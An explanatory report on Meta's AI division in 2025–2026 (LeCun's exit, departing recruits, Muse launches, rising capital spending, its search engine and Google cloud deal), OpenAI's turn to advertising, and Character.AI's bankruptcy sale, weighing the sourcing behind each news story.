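Summaries overstated the story. Heise wrote that LeCun had considered leaving Meta, but the sources had said only that he considered leaving his post at FAIR. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cited all six people for the existence of the review, although only two had described it in the original. It did include a useful detail from the full story, that LeCun was also reacting to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao, a recruit from OpenAI, as the new division's chief scientist.

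Huang and Weinberg wrote that Meta wanted FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Competitors can learn from a published paper which idea worked, without repeating the failed experiments that came before it. Meta was offering some researchers enormous sums partly for what they knew, so it made little sense to give the same kind of knowledge away.

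The scientific case for publishing research is that other people can find mistakes in it and build on it. FAIR developed PyTorch, free software for building AI models that is used far beyond Meta. Publishing also lets researchers prove their ability to future employers, so restricting it can make good people harder to hire. Meta also gained from other companies' openness. In January its engineers had studied DeepSeek's methods, and Llama 4 used the same general design. A company does best if it keeps its own results secret while everyone else publishes, but if every company keeps its results secret, they all lose access to one another's work.

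Later in October Meta cut roughly 600 of the several thousand jobs in the division. Axios reported the cuts exclusively in *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). They affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Wang wrote in a memo that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Meta expected most of the people affected to find other jobs at the company.

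LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. His departure lends considerable support to Huang and Weinberg's report that he was unhappy, but the review may have been a minor reason for it. He had argued for years that large language models could reason and plan only superficially, and Meta was now putting most of its effort into them. His startup works on "world models", which are meant to learn how physical environments behave.

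### The division in 2026

Some of the most expensive recruits didn't stay long. Pang left for OpenAI after about seven months, despite a package reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years, according to Business Today (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* notes that the pay depended on him meeting specific milestones, so he may have received only a fraction of it. The same article, citing The Information, says he had told colleagues he was happy at Meta. Tulloch left in September 2026, less than a year after joining. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant.

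Meta could still attract people. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, a prominent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, then Thinking Machines, then OpenAI again, joined the division in August. Researchers moved so often between the same few companies that one departure is weak evidence of how well Meta's division was run.

Discontent spread well beyond the AI researchers. Meta laid off 10% of all its employees in 2026, while its revenue and profit were at record levels. Gergely estimates in *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave* that it also moved 20–30% of its software engineers to data labelling with almost no notice. Meta had invested a year earlier in Scale AI, which hired people to do similar work. The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'* describes the revolt that followed in an applied AI unit. That unit works with Meta Superintelligence Labs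 but reports to Meta's chief technology officer, so its troubles aren't direct evidence about Wang's management.

Wang's division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The Muse app, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its user, followed in the United States on 8 September and was downloaded more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to figures quoted by Witman. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, the division's first model that Meta calls frontier-class, meaning comparable with the best available. Meta had therefore caught up a good deal with its competitors since Llama 4, despite Pang's departure.

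The recovery was expensive. Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Wang recalled that in late 2025 Li had repeatedly warned him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A popular free app is a better result than she feared, but it alone doesn't cover the cost of the data centres.

Wang was still running the division in November 2026, when he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraints. He argued that this outcome was not inevitable. According to Lichtenberg's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026), he cited as evidence that Meta had held Muse back for months before releasing it.

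## Meta's dealings with rivals, and the search for revenue at Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI

Meta competed with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for researchers and users, but it also relied on some of their products and considered relying on more. Between October 2024 and August 2025, Huang reported that Meta had signed a cloud contract with Google, that it was still building its own search engine, and that its executives had discussed putting competitors' models in Meta's apps.

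### A search engine in reserve

In 2024 Meta AI got news, sports results and share prices from Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, because a language model's training data doesn't include the latest events. On 28 October that year, Huang reported in The Information that Meta was working on its own search engine to supply this information.

A search engine needs a crawler and an index. The crawler is a program that downloads a web page, follows its links to other pages, and downloads those too. The index, like the one at the back of a book, lists the pages on which each word appears. When someone asks Meta AI who won a match, the search engine can look up the team's name in the index, pick the most relevant recent pages and pass them to the language model, which writes the answer. The crawler has to keep running so that the index includes new pages, such as reports of last night's match.

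Someone who had spoken with the search team told Huang that Meta hoped to rely less on Google and Bing. Another person, who was involved in the strategy, said the search engine could also serve as a backup if either company withdrew. Engadget's summary of the full story, *Meta is reportedly developing a search engine for its chatbot*, adds that Meta had been indexing the web for at least eight months and that Xueyuan Su, a senior engineering manager, led the work.

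According to Engadget, the worry came partly from Meta's experience with Apple. In 2021 Apple introduced an iPhone privacy feature that limited how apps could track people, and Meta said this would cost it more than $10 billion in advertising revenue. Meta couldn't avoid the change because it didn't control the phones. Google and Microsoft could have done similar damage to Meta AI by cutting off its search results, and both had their own chatbots to promote. Even a mediocre search engine would have given Meta a fallback and a stronger position in price negotiations.

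Meta had disclosed its crawler that summer, saying only that it was for "training AI models or improving products". This confirmed that Meta was collecting web pages, but it could have wanted them just to train Llama, so the evidence for a search engine came from Huang's sources. Sriram's *Meta builds AI search engine to cut Google, Bing reliance* reports that Meta didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Sriram's summary mentions only one of Huang's sources, the person involved in the strategy, which makes Huang's sourcing look thinner than it was.

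Meta had other ways to reduce its dependence. The week before Huang's story, it had announced that Meta AI would use Reuters articles to answer questions about current events. OpenAI, which had far more users, also relied on Bing to answer such questions.

### Talks about models and a contract for servers

In August 2025 Huang and Palazzolo reported in The Information that leaders of Meta Superintelligence Labs had discussed using Google's Gemini model to write Meta AI's text answers. They had also discussed using OpenAI's models in Meta AI and in other AI features of Meta's apps. The report relied on one person for the Gemini discussions and another for the OpenAI discussions.

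Such a deal would have made some sense because Llama 4 had disappointed and the new division would not release its first model until the following April. Another company's model could have improved Meta AI in the meantime, though Meta would have been paying a competitor for the model behind its main chatbot. Meta could have used its own index to find information and Gemini to turn it into answers, so the talks don't show that its search engine had failed.

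Meta was not giving up on its own models at the time of the reported talks. By October 2026 it had released Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, so it had much less reason to borrow a model.

In August 2025, shortly before the story about those talks, Kevin McLaughlin and Huang reported in The Information that Google had struck a deal to provide Meta with servers, storage, networking and other services. Two people confirmed the agreement, and one of them valued it at more than $10 billion over six years. That made it one of the largest known contracts in the 17-year history of Google's cloud business.

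Two news agencies quickly found their own sources. Reuters, in a story Al Arabiya carried as *Meta signs over $10 bln deal with Google* (2025), cited someone familiar with the matter for the same value and length. *Meta makes huge cloud computing deal with Google* (SpaceDaily, 2025) says that AFP's source confirmed The Information's report and that Meta declined to comment. This is better support than stories that only repeat the report and credit it, but the agencies may have spoken to one of The Information's sources, since AFP's source made the same comparison with the cloud unit's 17-year history.

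The $10 billion, six-year contract averages about $1.7 billion a year. Meta spent more than 40 times as much, $72.2 billion, on its own data centres and other long-term assets in 2025. The contract therefore looks like a supplement to Meta's own computing power, useful because a company can rent servers long before it can finish a new data centre. ETCentric's *Meta Secures $10 Billion Deal with Google Cloud for AI Efforts* (2025) describes it as Google Cloud's first agreement with Meta, which continued to use Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Because Meta had three cloud suppliers and its own data centres, it depended less on Google for computing than it had for search.

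Huang also covered partnerships that the companies announced themselves, including Meta's August 2025 partnership with Midjourney, a startup that makes AI image generators. Her author page at The Information lists that coverage without an "Exclusive" label.

### Paying for the data centres

Meta's costs kept rising after these stories. Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, which for Meta increasingly means data centres and their chips. Free cash flow is roughly the cash left after running costs and capital spending. The figures below come from Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

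| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $31 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's quarterly capital spending rose by 80% in a year, and its free cash flow turned negative. Meta planned to move money to AI from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality division, and to create a new class of stock. Its operating profit also fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026, but largely because of a $10 billion settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety.

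Huang had covered several of Meta's plans to earn more, as well as its requests for help with Llama's training costs. In an early 2025 newsletter, she described the group that Clara Shih was building to make AI tools for businesses. Meta had hired Shih from Salesforce, a business software company, where she ran the AI division. Several members of her team had worked on business messaging, which lets companies chat with customers in Meta's apps. Others came from Marketplace, Facebook's section for buying and selling, and from Workplace, the collaboration software that Meta was about to close.

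Meta's experience with businesses was a reasonable place to start looking for AI revenue. A shop that already answers customers on WhatsApp might want an AI program to handle routine questions about opening hours or deliveries. Meta could charge for the program, or benefit indirectly if better service led the shop to buy more messages and advertising. But the closure of Workplace suggested that even a company with billions of users can struggle to sell software to other companies.

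Llama was harder to sell because anyone could download it. Huang reported that Meta had asked Justin Osofsky, who used to run sales to small and medium-sized businesses, to plan how to bring it to market. Meta was also advertising for a "director of public sector enablement" to promote its AI to federal, state and local government, and for other staff to help agencies, their contractors and large companies use its models. It had begun allowing the US military to use them in November 2024.

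Wider use of Llama would not have brought in much money directly. Huang wrote that Meta wanted to make Llama the industry standard, which could benefit the company in other ways. If most developers build their tools around one model, its owner can use those tools too and can more easily hire people who know the system. Those benefits are real but hard to put in a budget, and a competitor can also use a free model. Job advertisements are good evidence of Meta's intentions, and readers can check them without trusting an unnamed source, but they don't show that any agency became a major user.

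Advertising was a more familiar source of revenue. In June 2025 Huang wrote an item for The Information headlined "WhatsApp to Show Ads for the First Time". Meta had owned WhatsApp since 2014 without using it for advertising, its main business. The change gave Meta another place to sell ads, besides Facebook and Instagram, and did not depend on customers paying for a chatbot or a model.

By late 2026 Meta's existing business was still paying for most of its AI. Its third-quarter revenue was $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier. Gerut quotes the analyst Melissa Otto as saying that investors still wanted to know how the spending would benefit shareholders. In June 2026 Jyoti Mann reported in The Information, citing internal documents, that Meta was also considering charging users up to $200 a month for Hatch, a planned AI agent that would carry out tasks for them.

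### Former Meta staff at OpenAI

OpenAI, by contrast, had customers who paid for AI but no advertising business, and it needed far more money than subscriptions brought in. In an October 2025 feature for The Information, "OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era", Huang, Woo and Palazzolo argued that OpenAI was adopting Meta's methods for gaining users and revenue, and hiring many former Meta employees.

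They open with Fidji Simo, who rose to head Facebook during a decade at Meta and joined OpenAI in 2025 as chief executive of applications. At her first all-staff meeting, according to two current employees, she acknowledged that she and many others had come from Meta. She said she didn't want to repeat her time there, but not everyone was reassured.

The feature's main evidence on hiring is a count of LinkedIn profiles. About 630 people who listed OpenAI as their employer had previously worked for Meta, roughly 20% of OpenAI's staff of about 3,000. One employee said there were enough of them to have their own Slack channel. The count is much easier to check than most of Huang's inside information. It could be too low because some employees don't have a LinkedIn profile, or too high because some people forget to update theirs after leaving.

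It is less clear how much the 20% matters. Meta is one of the largest employers of software engineers near San Francisco, so any fast-growing company there would hire many people from Meta. A similar count for former Google staff would help show whether Meta's share was unusual. The figure also includes people who may have worked on data centres or research rather than advertising. Simo's appointment is stronger evidence of OpenAI's direction, because she had authority over its products and had helped to build Facebook's advertising business.

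Events soon supported what the feature said about advertising. In October 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort. Axios' *OpenAI gets a Meta-style makeover with ads* (2026), which cites the LinkedIn count, reported that OpenAI would begin testing ads in February 2026, less than four months after the feature appeared. OpenAI said ads would let more people use its tools free or with fewer limits, and promised ChatGPT's answers would be "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising".

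*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model works out what a user wants from several messages, and advertisers then compete in an auction for the ad space. If someone asks ChatGPT about a week's walking in Scotland and later complains of wet feet, a model that considers both messages can infer that a boot maker might want to reach them, even though they never typed "waterproof boots". This would be harder for a search engine that sees one query at a time.

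Much of the unease comes from OpenAI's ability to use private conversations to choose ads, which it can do while keeping its promise about answers. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and expect the answers to be for their benefit. Axios also pointed out that advertising gives OpenAI a stronger reason to keep people chatting, which is the part of Facebook's history that worried some of its employees. Axios expected the ads to start modestly and become more aggressive over time, and compared this pattern to Google's.

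OpenAI announced at the end of August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that ChatGPT advertising had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. The Information later reported in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* that the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. But several days before OpenAI's August announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn of poor results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

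In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that OpenAI's annualised ad revenue had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that an annualised rate projects recent sales over a full year. Cyber Monday is one of the biggest days for online shopping, so $2 billion is probably the better guide to an ordinary month. Even at the higher rate, OpenAI would take a year to earn from ads, Meta's main source of income, what Meta took in every four or five days in the third quarter.

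### Character.AI's search for a buyer

Character.AI let people chat with imitations of anime characters, celebrities and historical figures. It had millions of users and, like OpenAI, needed more revenue from them. Huang first reported on its difficulties in The Information in 2024, writing that it was considering deals with Google and Meta. That August, Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

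Google's deal with Character.AI was what PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* calls a "reverse acquihire", in which a large company hires a startup's founders and researchers and pays to license its technology without buying the company. The article reports at least six such deals since early 2024, including Google's deal with the leaders of Windsurf, whose remaining business Cognition then bought. Investors can profit from such a deal, but the remaining employees are left with a product and few of the people who invented it. At Character.AI, the employees took over ownership.

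In August 2025 Natasha Mascarenhas, Huang and Valida Pau reported in The Information that Character.AI had discussed a sale with potential buyers, bankers and staff, according to three people who had spoken to its executives. A fourth person, with direct knowledge of the fundraising talks, said executives had also discussed raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

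Financial details in PYMNTS's summary help explain why Character.AI needed a buyer or more money. It had about 20 million monthly users but was earning only about $30 million a year, or roughly $1.50 per user. Most of that came from subscriptions at $9.99 a month, which implies at most about 250,000 subscribers, or one user in 80. The company had stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. This saved on research, but running the models still cost millions of dollars a month. It had also begun selling ads.

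Character.AI also faced legal problems. In August 2025 it was fighting two lawsuits alleging that it had exposed children to harmful content, and the Texas attorney general was investigating its marketing. A buyer would have had to consider the possible damages and the cost of making the product safer for teenagers, who were among its most enthusiastic users. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits in 2026, including some alleging that its chatbots had pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

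The talks that Huang and her colleagues reported didn't save the company. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under a court's supervision.

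The winning bidder for the app, brand and models was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created weeks earlier. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and Harrison Dupré identifies it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

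The two bids total about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of the valuation that executives had discussed with investors about 16 months earlier. The comparison is a little unfair because buyers in a bankruptcy auction know the seller has few alternatives. But the earlier figure, which The Information's reporters attributed to someone who knew about the talks, was only what executives hoped investors would accept and didn't show what the company was worth.

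Character.AI's most valuable remaining asset may have been its users' attachment to their characters and chat histories, which also made the sale contentious. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block it, saying the data included the intimate conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI responded that the buyer would continue to run the service and that the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.
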